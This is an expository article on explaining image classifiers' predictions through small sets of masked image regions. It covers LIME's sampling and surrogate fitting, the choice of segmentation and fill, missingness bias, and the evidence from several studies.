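# Explaining an Image Classifier's Prediction by a Small Set of Image Regions

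## What is being explained and what counts as an answer

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns a probability for each class on a fixed list, such as "daisy" or "acoustic guitar". The class with the highest probability is the picture's predicted label. Most classifiers today are neural networks with millions of learned parameters, and reading the parameters does not explain why a particular photograph was labeled a daisy. Some explanation methods therefore don't use the network's internals. The user divides the photograph into patches, covers some of them, runs the classifier again and checks how the probability changes. The explanation is a small set of patches on which the prediction depends.

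Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, give an example of how this sort of probing can help. They ran ResNet50, a widely used network, on a photograph of several sheep, and it predicted that the photograph also contained a cow. By covering random parts of the picture, they found that the evidence for "cow" lay on the one black sheep. The network may have made this mistake because its training pictures contained few black sheep. That is a guess, but the probing made it specific enough to check, which the label "cow" alone would not have done.

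This kind of explanation is about the classifier, not the photograph. If a network recognises cows by the grass they stand on, a correct explanation of its "cow" prediction includes the grass, even if a person would have pointed at the animal.

### One image, one class, one probability

The user of these methods can query the classifier but cannot see its internals. A query means sending in an image and reading off the probabilities, which takes one run of the classifier, called a forward pass. Running time is usually measured in forward passes because they tend to take up most of it. Because these methods use only inputs and outputs, they work on any classifier, including kinds that have not been built yet.

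Gradient methods compute how the class probability responds to a tiny change in each pixel, which can take far less computation than query-based methods. *What Does LIME Really See in Images?* (Garreau and Mardaoui, 2021) compares 20 gradient evaluations for one gradient method with 1,000 queries for a default run of a query-based one. However, gradient methods need access to the network's internals, and a single gradient can be close to zero, and so uninformative, when the network is confident.

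The thing to be explained is the probability that the classifier gives to one class on one image. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016), the paper that introduced the method LIME, explains each class separately. In its best-known example, the three likeliest classes for one picture were "electric guitar" (0.32), "acoustic guitar" (0.24) and "Labrador" (0.21), and the explanation for each rested on different parts of the picture. The top label was wrong, since the guitar was acoustic, and the explanation traced the error to the fretboard. Wrong predictions can therefore be explained just as right ones can.

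The probabilities for all classes sum to 1, so if someone covers the part of the picture that counts towards "Labrador", the probability of "Labrador" falls and the probability of at least one other class must rise. The probability of "electric guitar" may well go up, even though the guitar in the picture hasn't changed.

### The Inception networks

Much of the early work on these methods used Google's Inception family of image classifiers. *Going deeper with convolutions* (Szegedy, Liu and colleagues, 2014) presented the first Inception network, also known as GoogLeNet. It has 22 layers, takes a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels and returns probabilities for the 1,000 classes of the ImageNet challenge, a yearly image recognition competition. An ensemble of these networks won the challenge in 2014. The classes are fine-grained and include both "Siberian husky" and "Eskimo dog". The LIME paper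 cites this network for its guitar example.

*Rethinking the Inception Architecture for Computer Vision* (Szegedy, Vanhoucke and colleagues, 2015) introduced Inception V3 a year later. The network takes an image of 299 by 299 pixels, with three colour values per pixel, and outputs 1,000 class probabilities. It has just under 25 million parameters, and one forward pass takes about 5 billion multiplications and additions, roughly three times as many as the first Inception network needed. On the ImageNet validation images, its top class was wrong 21.2% of the time, and the right class was missing from its top five 5.6% of the time. These error rates were the state of the art in December 2015.

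V3 matters here mainly because *Streaming Weak Submodularity* (Elenberg, Dimakis and colleagues, 2017) used it to test STREAK, an algorithm that searches for a good set of patches directly. The paper added a new final layer and retrained the network to distinguish five types of flower instead of the original 1,000 classes, so the question became why the model labelled an image a rose or a daisy, for example. Later networks have long since overtaken V3, and in 2026 it is a historical reference point. The early papers measured speed and quality on this network or its predecessor, and their results may not carry over to other networks.

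### From patches to a function

A region, or superpixel, is a patch of similar and usually adjoining pixels that a method keeps or removes as a whole. Every pixel belongs to exactly one region. An input to V3 has 89,401 pixels, and Elenberg and colleagues divided each image into at most 30 regions, so the average region covers at least about 3,000 pixels. Segmentation programs vary widely in how many regions they produce. Garreau and Mardaoui got about 60 regions per image on average with LIME's default program.

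A masked copy is the image with some regions kept and the others painted over. The paint is the fill: a flat grey, say, or the average colour of the region that it covers. Garreau and Mardaoui write the operation as a formula for each pixel. Let z_j be 1 if region j stays and 0 if it goes. Then a pixel u in region j gets the value

x_u = z_j · (original value of u) + (1 − z_j) · (fill value at u)

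in each colour channel. With every z_j equal to 1 this gives back the original photograph, and with every z_j equal to 0 it gives a picture made of nothing but fill.

Let S be any set of regions. The value f(S) is the probability that the classifier gives to the explained class when only the regions in S remain and the fill covers the rest. Computing f(S) once takes one forward pass. For V3 and the label "daisy", f(S) is the probability of "daisy" on the masked copy that shows S. The notation omits the fill, but the same regions on grey and on a blurred background make two different images, and the classifier may give them different probabilities.

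Elenberg and colleagues point out that f is not monotone in general, meaning that it can fall as S grows. Showing more of the image can lower the probability of the class, and one reason is the competition between classes described above.

### Three forms of answer

The question "Which regions does the prediction depend on?" has at least three readings. *Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) sorts 26 explanation methods by three choices: how a method removes features, which behaviour of the model it explains, and how it summarizes each feature's influence. Two people who agree on the regions, the fill and the class have the same function f, but they can still disagree about how to summarize the regions' influence.

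An explanation can give every region a weight. LIME does this by fitting a linear model to the classifier's outputs on randomly masked copies of the image. RISE (Randomized Input Sampling for Explanation), by Petsiuk and colleagues, gives each pixel the average class probability over the random masks that leave it visible. Weights rank all the regions, and in LIME a negative weight marks a region that counts against the class. To get a small set, the user takes the regions with the highest weights, typically five. However, each weight describes a single region, and the prediction may depend on combinations of regions. If two regions carry the same evidence, both may have high weights even though the second adds nothing once the first is included. Ribeiro and colleagues concede that if the classifier is strongly non-linear even close to the image, there may be no faithful linear explanation.

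One may also ask for the best set within a budget. The budget k is the largest number of regions that the explanation may contain, and the task is

maximise f(S) subject to |S| ≤ k,

where |S| is the number of regions in S. This is the problem that Elenberg and colleagues pose, with k = 5. A low k keeps the explanation readable. The value now belongs to the set as a whole, so overlap between regions and cooperation between them both count as they should. In exchange the user gets no ranking within the set and learns nothing about the regions outside it. Nor does a best set have to be a good one: if the classifier needs eight regions to recognise the flower, the best five may leave the probability of "daisy" at 0.1, and they are still the best five. And since f is not monotone, the best set may have fewer than k members.

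The remaining option is to fix the probability and let the size vary. A sufficient set is a set of regions that preserves the prediction when the fill covers everything else, and the task is to find the smallest one:

minimise |S| subject to f(S) ≥ t,

where t is a threshold that the user picks. Some will prefer to ask only that the class keep its first place among all the classes, whatever its probability. This is a different demand, because with 1,000 classes a class can come first with a probability of 0.32, as the electric guitar did. In both versions the user knows that the explanation is enough to produce the prediction, but not in advance how large it will be, and a set of 25 regions out of 30 explains very little.

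Solving the budget problem exactly for k = 1, 2, 3 and so on also solves the smallest-set problem. Let F(k) be the highest f(S) that any set of at most k regions attains. The smallest set that reaches t has as many regions as the lowest k for which F(k) ≥ t, so the search can stop at that k. Weights have no such exact link to either problem.

Some predictions have no good answer in any of these forms. Ribeiro and colleagues mention a model that labels sepia-toned photographs "retro". The evidence is the tint, which covers the whole picture, so keeping or removing patches does not isolate it.

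### Why not try every set

The obvious way to find the best set is to compute f for every candidate and take the highest. With 30 regions there are

30 · 29 · 28 · 27 · 26 / (5 · 4 · 3 · 2 · 1) = 142,506

sets of exactly five regions, and 174,437 if one also counts the smaller ones. Each needs its own forward pass. Elenberg and colleagues write that one evaluation of a large network can take a few seconds. At a single second each, the sets of size five alone take almost forty hours, for one class on one photograph.

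On hardware that processes a thousand images per second, those forty hours shrink to under two and a half minutes, so exhaustive search is feasible today for a small network and a coarse division of the image, and it can be a useful check on cleverer methods. But the number of sets grows much faster than the number of regions or the budget. Going from 30 regions to 60 raises the number of five-region sets to 5,461,512. Keeping 30 regions and raising the budget to ten, the limit that Ribeiro and colleagues used for the guitar picture, gives 30,045,015 sets of size ten, which would take more than eight hours at the same speed. The smallest-set problem has no size limit, and 30 regions have over a billion subsets. Practical methods compute f on a tiny fraction of these sets, often a thousand or fewer, and they differ in which sets they pick and what they infer about the rest.

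### Two invented classifiers

Real classifiers make poor teaching examples because nobody knows the right answer beforehand. Two invented classifiers, each for an image with four regions (A, B, C and D), are small enough to write out in full.

In the redundant example, f is 0.6 if A, B or both are present, plus 0.2 if C is present. For instance, a photograph could show a daisy in A and another in B, either of which is enough for the 0.6, and some foliage in C that adds the 0.2.

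In the joint example, f is 0.7 if A and B are both present, plus 0.2 if C is present. This could happen if a single object spans A and B and the classifier recognises it only when both halves are visible.

D never matters in either example, so the sixteen possible sets reduce to eight rows. Adding D to any row leaves the values unchanged.

| Regions kept | f, redundant example | f, joint example |
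| --- | --- | --- |
| none | 0 | 0 |
| A | 0.6 | 0 |
| B | 0.6 | 0 |
| C | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| A, B | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| A, C | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| B, C | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| A, B, C | 0.8 | 0.9 |

Both functions are monotone, which makes them easier to work with than a real network. With a budget of two regions, the best sets in the redundant example are {A, C} and {B, C}, tied at 0.8, the value of the whole image. In the joint example, the best pair is {A, B}, at 0.7. If the threshold is 0.5, the smallest sufficient set in the redundant example is A alone or B alone, which differs from the best pair even though the two questions sound alike. In the joint example, {A, B} is also the smallest sufficient set.

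The table alone does not determine the regions' weights. In the redundant example, A adds 0.6 when B is hidden and nothing when B is visible. In the joint example, A adds nothing when B is hidden and 0.7 when B is visible. Any single weight for A combines these two cases in proportions that depend on the method.

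## Dividing the image into regions and removing some of them

The function f(S) is defined only once the user has chosen how to divide the image into regions and what to put in place of a removed region. The two invented classifiers came with four predefined regions, but a photograph has none.

### How quickshift and SLIC draw the borders

LIME divides images with an algorithm called quickshift unless the user picks something else. Quickshift treats every pixel as a point with five coordinates, two for its position and three for its colour, so two points are close if the pixels are near each other in the picture and look alike. Garreau (2022), in *How to scale hyperparameters for quickshift image segmentation*, describes the version in the scikit-image software library. It starts by giving each pixel p a density,

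P(p) = Σ exp(−d(p, q)² / (2h²)),

where d(p, q) is the distance between p and q in the five coordinates and h is a setting, the kernel size. The sum runs over all pixels q in a square window that reaches 3h pixels from p in each direction. A pixel with many similar pixels around it gets a high density, and a little random noise breaks ties.

Quickshift then links each pixel to the closest pixel in its window that has a higher density. Following these links leads to a peak, which is a pixel with no denser pixel in its window. Finally, quickshift cuts every link longer than a second setting, the maximum distance. Each group of pixels that are still linked becomes a region.

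Each region has one peak, so the user can't know the number of regions before running the algorithm. Flat areas cause the most trouble because their peaks fall at random. In a patch of clear sky, for example, the densities differ only because of camera noise. If N pixels are within reach of a pixel, itself included, it has the highest density among them with probability 1/N, so a flat area of A pixels has about A/N peaks. With scikit-image's default settings (a kernel size of 5 and a maximum distance of 10), about 314 other pixels are within reach, and a flat square of 100 by 100 pixels breaks into about 32 regions. Garreau shows a real photograph in which one plain area is split into 56 regions.

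Quickshift does much better at sharp edges. A pixel beside an edge has similar pixels on only one side, so density rises with distance from the edge. The links therefore point away from the edge and rarely cross it.

By the same argument, doubling both the kernel size and the maximum distance should divide the number of regions by four. Garreau proves this for flat areas and a simplified quickshift, and also tests it on 748 ImageNet images. The number fell by a factor of 3.7 on average with no maximum distance, but by 14.4 when the maximum distance started at 10. *An Adversarial Approach for Explaining the Predictions of Deep Neural Networks* (2020) gives LIME's settings as a kernel size of 4 and a maximum distance of 200. With a window that reaches only 12 pixels, almost no links should be that long, so the rule should work fairly well for LIME.

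The main alternative is SLIC (Simple Linear Iterative Clustering), which lets the user ask for a number of regions. Schallner, Rabold and colleagues (2019), in *Effect of Superpixel Aggregation on Explanations in LIME*, set out its steps. For an image of N pixels and r wanted regions, SLIC places r centres on a regular grid with a spacing of g = √(N/r) pixels. For an Inception V3 input and 30 regions, g is about 55. It nudges each centre to the flattest spot in the surrounding 3 by 3 pixels, so that no centre sits on an edge. Each pixel then joins the nearest centre in its neighbourhood, by the distance

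D = √(d_c² + (d_s/g)² · m²),

where d_c is the difference in colour, d_s is the distance in the picture and m is a setting for how much position counts. A large m gives compact, squarish regions, and a small m lets the borders follow colour. Each centre moves to the average colour and position of its pixels, and SLIC repeats the assignment until the centres more or less stop moving. Stray pixels that have lost contact with their region join a neighbouring one.

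### Grids, outlines drawn by hand and learned segmenters

Quickshift and SLIC group pixels by colour and position, without any information about objects. They therefore split a black-and-white cow into several regions, and may put a brown dog in the same region as a brown sofa.

A fixed grid uses even less information, since it doesn't depend on the picture. It gives exactly the number of regions the user wants, and its borders don't follow the outlines of objects, which is useful when the removed regions are filled in.

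A person can also draw the borders. *LIMEcraft* (Hryniewska, Grudzień and Biecek, 2021) presents a tool in which the user outlines an object or uploads an existing outline, such as a radiologist's marking of a lung lesion. A clustering algorithm then divides the inside and the outside separately, each into as many regions as the user chooses, so no region crosses the outline. In one photograph of a skin lesion, ordinary LIME had divided the lesion into only two regions and the rest of the picture much more finely. With LIMEcraft, the user can divide the lesion more finely than the rest.

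The evidence for LIMEcraft is thin. In a test on ten handwritten digits with growing amounts of noise, its explanations changed less than LIME's when the noise was strong. But the hand-drawn outline stayed fixed throughout, so some of that stability came from the set-up. In a survey of 20 people, LIMEcraft got better ratings than LIME on every question. The main risk, which Hryniewska and colleagues point out, is that people don't outline things they don't expect to matter. LIMEcraft still divides the rest of the image into regions, so if the classifier recognises cows by the grass, the explanation can still include the grass. But if the user divides the background into a few large regions, the grass will be grouped with other parts of the background.

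Learned segmenters try to outline objects without a person's help. The best known is Segment Anything, a neural network trained on a very large image collection to outline whatever is in a picture. *Beyond Pixels* (Knab, Marton and Bartelt, 2024) uses it to divide the image into regions for LIME. Segment Anything returns overlapping outlines (a person, and also the person's clothes), so the method arranges them in a tree, keeps the top level and gives any leftover pixels to the nearest region. It also discards outlines of fewer than 500 pixels. A user who wants more detail can run a second round that splits only the regions with the highest weights into their parts.

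Knab and colleagues compared Segment Anything with four older segmenters on 100 ImageNet images, using a network called EfficientNetB4. They tuned the older segmenters to produce about as many regions as Segment Anything, an average of 21 per image. Each explanation had at most three regions. Removing those regions changed the prediction on 72 images with Segment Anything, 39 with SLIC and 33 with quickshift. Keeping only those regions left the prediction unchanged on 77 images with Segment Anything, 74 with SLIC, 68 with quickshift and 79 with watershed, an older algorithm that grows regions outward from marked starting points.

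Whole-object regions helped a lot with finding what the classifier can't do without, but hardly at all with finding what is enough for its prediction. This makes sense because removing a region that covers a whole dog removes all of the dog, whereas removing three SLIC pieces may leave a fourth that still shows an ear. Segment Anything's explanations were also somewhat larger (0.17 on the study's size measure, against 0.15 for SLIC and 0.12 for quickshift), which may account for part of the gap. Knab and colleagues were testing their own method, and report that its advantage was smaller for ResNet, a network with smaller inputs.

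People prefer such explanations. In the same study, 87 participants rated explanations of 20 images from 1 to 5, and those made with Segment Anything averaged 4.16, compared with 3.25 for the runner-up. *AttributionLab* (2023) also judged by eye that Segment Anything made LIME's results less noisy, both for a convolutional network and for a vision transformer. But an explanation can look sensible without describing the classifier correctly. If the network uses only the texture of the dog's fur, a region that covers the whole dog looks right but hides that fact.

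### Coarse regions and fine regions

The number of regions limits what any later method can find, and the invented classifiers show how.

In the redundant example, removing only A or only B changes nothing, so neither seems to matter, but removing both lowers the value from 0.8 to 0.2. If the segmenter had drawn A and B as one region, a single masked copy would have shown that the region matters. The same can happen when a dog is split into ten regions. If the classifier can recognise the dog from any five of them, removing any one makes no difference.

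The joint example has the opposite problem. Showing the pieces one at a time reveals nothing of the object, but a single region made of A and B would give a score of 0.7.

Coarse regions cause different problems. If the segmenter had merged A with D, which never matters, every explanation that includes A would also include D. No number of queries could show that D is irrelevant, because every masked copy would either keep both or remove both. A coarse region can also contain evidence both for and against the class. The two can cancel, so the region looks unimportant although both parts matter.

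The number of regions matters more when the explanation can include only k of them. Five regions out of 30 cover about a sixth of the image on average, but five out of 150 cover a thirtieth, which is too little for most objects. LIME also needs more masked copies for its weights to stabilize when there are more regions.

Choosing a suitable number of regions doesn't guarantee a good explanation, though. *An Adversarial Approach for Explaining the Predictions of Deep Neural Networks* has a photograph of a castle that two segmentations divide into 73 and 81 regions, and the explanations still differ in quality. The borders also need to fall between the things that the classifier distinguishes, and nobody knows beforehand whether they do.

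Schallner and colleagues tested how the segmenter affects LIME's explanations on microscope images of blood cells. They trained a ResNet50 to detect malaria, took 85 infected cells that it classified correctly and compared LIME's single most important region with the area people had marked as the parasite. They divided the area the two shared by the total area they covered together, so 1 is a perfect match. Quickshift with its default settings scored 0.52, SLIC 0.96 and compact watershed (a variant that favours evenly sized regions) 0.98.

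Schallner and colleagues had tuned the other methods to maximise this score but had left quickshift at its default settings. Quickshift reached 0.89 once they tuned it too, so the fair comparison is 0.89 against 0.96 and 0.98. Its lower initial score mainly shows that the default settings suited these images badly. The score also measures agreement with people, which is a reasonable stand-in for agreement with the network here only because the parasite really is the sign of infection and the network was right 96% of the time.

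*When Superpixels Fail on Documents* (Telnoff, Boros and colleagues, September 2026) offers a more informative comparison, using scanned documents. The team trained a ResNet-50 on RVL-CDIP, a collection of 400,000 scanned pages in 16 categories. They explained its predictions for invoices, budgets and forms with LIME, filling removed regions with black and varying only how they divided the page. Besides quickshift and SLIC, they tried a 4 by 4 grid and the boxes that text-recognition software draws around pieces of text. Some versions also included the area outside the text boxes, either as one region or divided by a grid.

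The table gives three scores. The surrogate fit measures how closely LIME's linear model reproduces the classifier's outputs on masked copies of the image, where 1 is perfect. The other two scores evaluate LIME's ranking of the regions. The insertion score is the average probability as regions are added to a blank image, most important first, and should be high. The deletion score is the average probability as regions are removed from the full image in the same order, and should be low.

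| Regions | Surrogate fit (R²) | Insertion | Deletion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Quickshift | 0.389 | 0.080 | 0.073 |
| SLIC | 0.218 | 0.374 | 0.089 |
| 4 × 4 grid | 0.508 | 0.589 | 0.126 |
| Text boxes only | 0.557 | 0.764 | 0.031 |
| Text boxes, rest as one region | 0.571 | 0.179 | 0.359 |
| Text boxes, rest cut by a 30 × 10 grid | 0.285 | 0.266 | 0.090 |

Text boxes alone did best on both ranking scores, and even the crude grid beat quickshift and SLIC on surrogate fit and insertion. Surprisingly, treating everything outside the boxes as one more region causes a drop from 0.764 to 0.179. The fill is a likely reason, because a page whose white paper has turned black looks nothing like a document. The version with text boxes only seems to leave the paper white, so some of its advantage may come from never removing the paper. Quickshift's low deletion score probably has a similar cause,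 since blacking out a few fragments may be enough to ruin the prediction, whatever their order.

The most practical result concerns a known flaw in the collection that an explanation should reveal. Many pages carry an identification code that gives away the category, and earlier work that Telnoff and colleagues cite found that classifiers rely on such codes in 25% to 50% of their predictions. In a sample of 60 pages, LIME with text boxes ranked the code first on 15. On those 15 pages, LIME with SLIC ranked the code among its top five regions only 5 times. On the other 10, the code's average rank was about 39 and its lowest was 71. The code is small, and SLIC had merged it with the blank paper around it.

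SLIC divided that page into at least 71 regions, which is far from coarse for a photograph. The regions were still too coarse for this page, and an auditor relying on them would have missed a real fault. This result rests on a few pages and one classifier.

### A fill that leaves the evidence in place

An ideal fill would remove all the information in a region and add none. The common choices are flat grey or black, the region's average colour (LIME's default), a blurred copy of the original, random noise, and plausible content generated by a second neural network, called an inpainter.

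Filling a region with its average colour often changes the image very little, because quickshift and SLIC build regions out of pixels with similar colours. A patch of blue sky, for example, still looks like blue sky afterwards. The classifier's output then barely changes, so the method treats the region as unimportant even if the prediction depends on it.

The shape of a removed region can also reveal what it contained, since a grey patch with the outline of a bird is still recognisable as a bird. Agarwal and Nguyen (2019), in *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models*, tested this on 1,000 photographs of birds. They covered each bird exactly along its outline and used an Inception V3 network to classify the species. The network had classified 92.3% of the original photographs correctly.

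| Fill over the bird | Still classified correctly |
| --- | --- |
| Blur | 26.4% |
| Grey | 13.3% |
| Inpainting | 8.9% |
| Random noise | 4.4% |

Some of what remains must be evidence from the background, since ducks tend to be on water. But the background was the same for all four fills, so the differences come from the fill. Blur leaves the most information about what was removed. When Agarwal and Nguyen blurred 2,000 entire photographs, the average probability of the original class was still 0.32. With blur as the fill and a threshold of t = 0.3, the smallest sufficient set for many images would therefore be empty.

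In *Inpainting Insights* (July 2026), Lindl, Chaves and Garreau tried eight simple fills on a picture that Inception V3 had labelled "band-aid". The fills included black, several medians, and the average colour of the region, of the whole image and of the neighbouring regions. LIME did not rank the band-aid as the most important region with any of them, but it did with an inpainter. They picked this picture because LIME fails on it, so it doesn't show how common such failures are, but it does show that choosing the fill colour more carefully doesn't always solve the problem.

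### A fill the classifier has never met

Noise removed the most evidence in the bird test, but it is also the least natural of the four fills. The classifier was not trained on photographs with patches of grey or noise, so the patches themselves can change its output.

Agarwal and Nguyen show how large this effect can be. A ResNet-50 assigned a probability of 0.832 to the correct class for a photograph of a freight car. The probability fell to 0.391 when a grey square covered part of the car, and to 0.003 when the car was fully visible but grey regions broke up the background. It more likely fell to 0.003 because the image no longer looked like a photograph than because the background matters far more than the car.

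They also checked which labels the network assigned to 100,000 of LIME's grey masked copies, made from 200 images. For about 20.5% of the copies, the top label was "jigsaw puzzle", "maze" or "hen-of-the-wood", a mushroom. When they used inpainting instead of grey, the labels were spread almost evenly. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) reproduces a similar case with a picture of a flatworm. A ResNet-50 labels the picture as something like "crossword puzzle" or "jigsaw puzzle" whether the regions removed are the most important, the least important or chosen at random. Researchers call this missingness bias.

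If nearly every masked copy gets a probability close to zero, whichever regions it shows, then f(S) contains almost no information about the regions, and the weights that LIME fits to it are mostly due to chance. Agarwal and Nguyen found this with a picture of a kuvasz, a white dog. The grey copies all scored near zero, and four of the five they display had "paper towel" as the top label. The inpainted copies mostly kept a high probability, except when the dog's eye was missing.

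Rahnama and Boström (2019), in *A study of data and label shift in the LIME framework*, tested whether LIME's masked copies could come from the same source as real images. They used maximum mean discrepancy, which measures the distance between two samples and has a threshold for deciding that they differ. For each of 188 ImageNet images, they compared the masked copies with real photographs of the class that Inception V3 had predicted. The test found a difference for all 188 images, even with samples of only 50, and the classifier's outputs on the two groups also differed in every case.

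This evidence is weaker than it sounds, because all the masked copies come from one photograph and the comparison images come from many. A set of natural variations on one photograph might well have failed the test too. The jigsaw puzzles are more convincing, because they show that the classifier responds to the grey.

### Generated content

Inpainting is meant to avoid both failures by replacing the object with something that could have been in a photograph. Agarwal and Nguyen's version of LIME used DeepFill, an inpainter from 2018. It brought modest gains on two measures, lowering the error in locating the object on ImageNet from 28.05% to 26.55% and improving the deletion score from 0.136 to 0.117, but made no real difference on a third.

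They also found that DeepFill worked well when it had to replace a bird and could see the background, but when it saw only the bird and had to invent the background, it produced scenery with feathers and beaks in it. Testing whether a small set of regions suffices, such as five out of 30, is the harder kind of task because the inpainter must fill in the other 25. The filled-in regions may then contain new evidence for the class, which makes f(S) too high.

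Lindl and colleagues replaced DeepFill with LaMa, a newer inpainter. They measured how natural the masked copies were with the Fréchet inception distance, which compares Inception V3's internal activations on real images and on filled ones. LaMa scored 6.7, filling each region with its average colour scored 30.5, and DeepFill scored 56.5, where lower is better. By this measure, DeepFill, which dates from 2018, made less natural images than a flat colour did, even though the reason for using an inpainter is to make them more natural. Apparently, generated content helps only if the inpainter is good.

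A good inpainter can also restore a removed object from traces left around it. In a photograph of rose hips, quickshift's regions left a thin rim of red pixels around the removed fruit, and LaMa used the rim to paint the rose hips back in. Lindl and colleagues solved this by widening every removed region by a few pixels. With 8 extra pixels, the rose hips disappeared and the probability dropped. However, the widened regions overlap their neighbours, so removing one region also removes part of those next to it.

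To judge the explanations, they cropped each image to the smallest rectangle around the highlighted regions, enlarged the crop, and checked whether the classifier still recognised the class. The score is the logarithm of the crop's share of the image minus the logarithm of the class probability, and lower is better. Over 100 images, ordinary LIME averaged −1.625 and the LaMa version −1.816 at its best setting, 3 extra pixels. This difference is equivalent to getting the same probability from a crop about 17% smaller. With 8 extra pixels, the LaMa version scored −1.692, slightly worse than DeepFill at the same setting (−1.744). The scores vary a lot from image to image, so a difference of this size on 100 images is at most weak evidence that LaMa improves the explanations. LaMa also nearly tripled the running time, from 4.4 to more than 12 seconds per explanation.

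A good inpainter makes masked copies more natural, but the evidence that it improves explanations is still weak. A grey fill is the same in every masked copy, whereas what LaMa paints over a region depends on which other regions are missing, so the same region can become a lawn in one copy and a wall in another. Lindl and colleagues suspect this is one reason their explanations varied more between repeated runs than ordinary LIME's.

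### Networks that can leave a patch out

Convolutional networks, such as ResNet and the Inception family, slide small filters across the whole grid of pixels, so every position needs a value. A vision transformer instead cuts the image into small square patches and processes them as a list of tokens, which can be shortened. *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* (2022) proposes removing a region by dropping its tokens, without filling the gap.

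Some evidence suggests that skipping the missing patches helps. *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* (2025) shows masked images that transformers still classify correctly when they skip these patches, while a ResNet-50 gives plausible but wrong answers. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* also reports that transformers suffer much less from missingness bias. The 2025 paper's examples were selected, so they don't establish how often transformers do better. Only the ResNet-50 received images with the missing regions filled in, so the comparison also doesn't show how much of the difference is due to the architecture and how much to the fill.

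Dropping tokens also has drawbacks. It requires changing how the network runs, so a user who can only query the classifier still has to paint over the region. The regions have to consist of whole patches, so their borders can't follow an object exactly. And if a transformer was trained only on complete images, an image with missing patches is still outside its training data, although a missing patch can't look like a jigsaw puzzle piece, as a painted-over one can.

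### Evidence that no region holds

Even with better borders and fills, removing regions can't isolate some evidence. One example is the model Ribeiro and colleagues mention that labels sepia-toned photographs "retro". Removing any one region leaves the rest of the picture sepia, so no region seems to matter, yet each region might look sufficient by itself because it carries the tint. This is the redundant example with every region in the role of A and B, and redrawing the borders can't help, because each new region would be sepia too. The default fill is a region's average colour, which is also sepia, so the tint remains even when every region is removed.

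Testing for such evidence requires changing a property of the image while leaving its content in place. LIMEcraft supports a simple form of this test, in which the user can recolour, move, rotate or resize a selected area and run the classifier again. Hryniewska and colleagues tried this on a skin lesion that a network had labelled a melanocytic nevus, a common mole, with a probability of 54.79%. After they changed the lesion's colour, the network labelled it a benign keratosis with a probability of 99.80%. Removing regions could have shown that the lesion affected the prediction, but could not have isolated the effect of its colour.

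## How LIME samples masked copies and fits a linear model

LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) takes its region weights from a surrogate, a simple model that predicts the classifier's output on a masked copy of the image based on which regions are present.

### The objective

Ribeiro and colleagues define the explanation as the surrogate g that minimises

L(f, g, π) + Ω(g).

L measures how badly g reproduces the classifier's outputs near the original image, and Ω measures how complex g is. This allows for many kinds of surrogate. For a decision tree, Ω could be the depth of the tree. For images they use a linear model and the loss

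L = Σ_i π_i · (f(S_i) − g(z_i))².

Here S_i is the set of regions kept in masked copy i, and z_i is the same set written as a list of ones and zeros. The factor π_i is the copy's closeness to the original image, so errors on closer copies count more. Ω is zero if g uses at most k regions and infinite otherwise, so LIME never exceeds k regions but doesn't accept a worse fit to use fewer.

Under this limit, LIME looks for the k regions that best predict the classifier's output across many masked copies. The problem of maximising f(S) has a similar budget, but its solution is the k regions that give the highest probability when shown alone. The two problems can have different answers even for a classifier with four regions.

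### From random masks to highlighted regions

The usual implementation is a Python package maintained by Ribeiro. By default it draws 1,000 masks, keeping each region with probability 1/2, independently of the others. It then overwrites the first mask with ones, so the first of the 1,000 copies is always the original photograph. Since a forward pass returns the probabilities of all classes, the package uses the same 1,000 passes to explain the five most likely classes.

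Next, the package computes how close each copy is to the original. It uses the cosine distance between the copy's mask and a mask of all ones. For a copy that keeps m of d regions, this works out as

D = 1 − √(m/d),

and the closeness is

π = exp(−D² / (2 · 0.25²)),

where 0.25 is the default kernel width. The original has a closeness of 1. A copy with three quarters of its regions has 0.87, one with half has 0.50, and one with a quarter has 0.14. As Garreau and Mardaoui point out, only the number of missing regions matters. Removing the sky, which may fill half the picture, counts the same as removing a pebble.

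The package then finds the intercept b and the region weights w_1, …, w_d that minimise

Σ_i π_i · (f(S_i) − b − Σ_j w_j z_ij)² + λ · Σ_j w_j²,

with λ = 1. This is a weighted ridge regression, in which the last term pulls the weights towards zero. With 1,000 copies the pull is tiny. The copies' average closeness is about 0.5 and the variance of a coin flip is 0.25, so the data term for each region is around 1,000 · 0.5 · 0.25 = 125, and adding 1 to it shrinks the weights by less than 1%. With only 100 copies they would shrink by about 7%.

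Finally, the package highlights the five regions with the highest positive weights. The user can also ask for the negative ones.

The package also returns two numbers for judging the fit. One is the surrogate's R², where 1 is a perfect fit and 0 is no better than always predicting the average. This R² is a little too high because the package computes it on the same copies it used for fitting. With 60 regions and 1,000 copies, a surrogate fitted to a classifier that returned random numbers would still have an R² of about 0.06. The other number is the surrogate's prediction for the unmasked image, which the user can compare with the classifier's actual probability.

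### Where the package departs from the paper

Anyone who reads the 2016 paper and then runs the package gets a somewhat different method.

| Step | Ribeiro and colleagues, 2016 | Python package, default |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Regions kept in a copy | Number drawn uniformly, then that many regions at random | Each region with probability 1/2 |
| Distance | Euclidean (L2) distance for images | Cosine distance between masks |
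| Closeness | exp(−D²/σ²) | exp(−D²/(2 · 0.25²)) |
| Fill | Grey | The region's average colour |
| Limit on regions | At most k, chosen with Lasso | None in the fit; the top five shown |
| Final fit | Least squares, no intercept | Ridge with penalty 1, with intercept |

Some of these differences are small. The two closeness formulas differ only by a factor of √2 in the width, though they apply to different distances. The fill matters more, for the reasons given in the previous section. The package's comments describe the default fill as the average colour of the image, but the code computes a separate average for each region.

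The change in sampling probably matters most. Quickshift divides an image into about 60 regions on average. If a coin flip decides whether to keep each of 60 regions, about 97% of the copies keep between 22 and 38, and fewer than one in 10,000 keeps at least 45. Under the paper's scheme, about a quarter of the copies keep at least 45.

The sampling scheme also affects how often an object that spans several regions appears whole. If the classifier recognises a dog only when all five of its regions are visible, the complete dog appears in 1 of 32 copies with coin flips and in about 1 of 6 with the paper's scheme. For ten regions, the figures are 1 in 1,024 and about 1 in 11, so with coin flips the default 1,000 copies would contain about one complete dog besides the original.

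It also makes the "local" in LIME's name doubtful. The closeness factor only reweights the sampled copies, and almost none of them are close to the original. With 60 regions and the default width, the factor raises the average share of visible regions only from 50% to about 51%. The default explanation therefore describes how the classifier behaves when about half the picture is missing, which may differ from how it behaves near the full picture.

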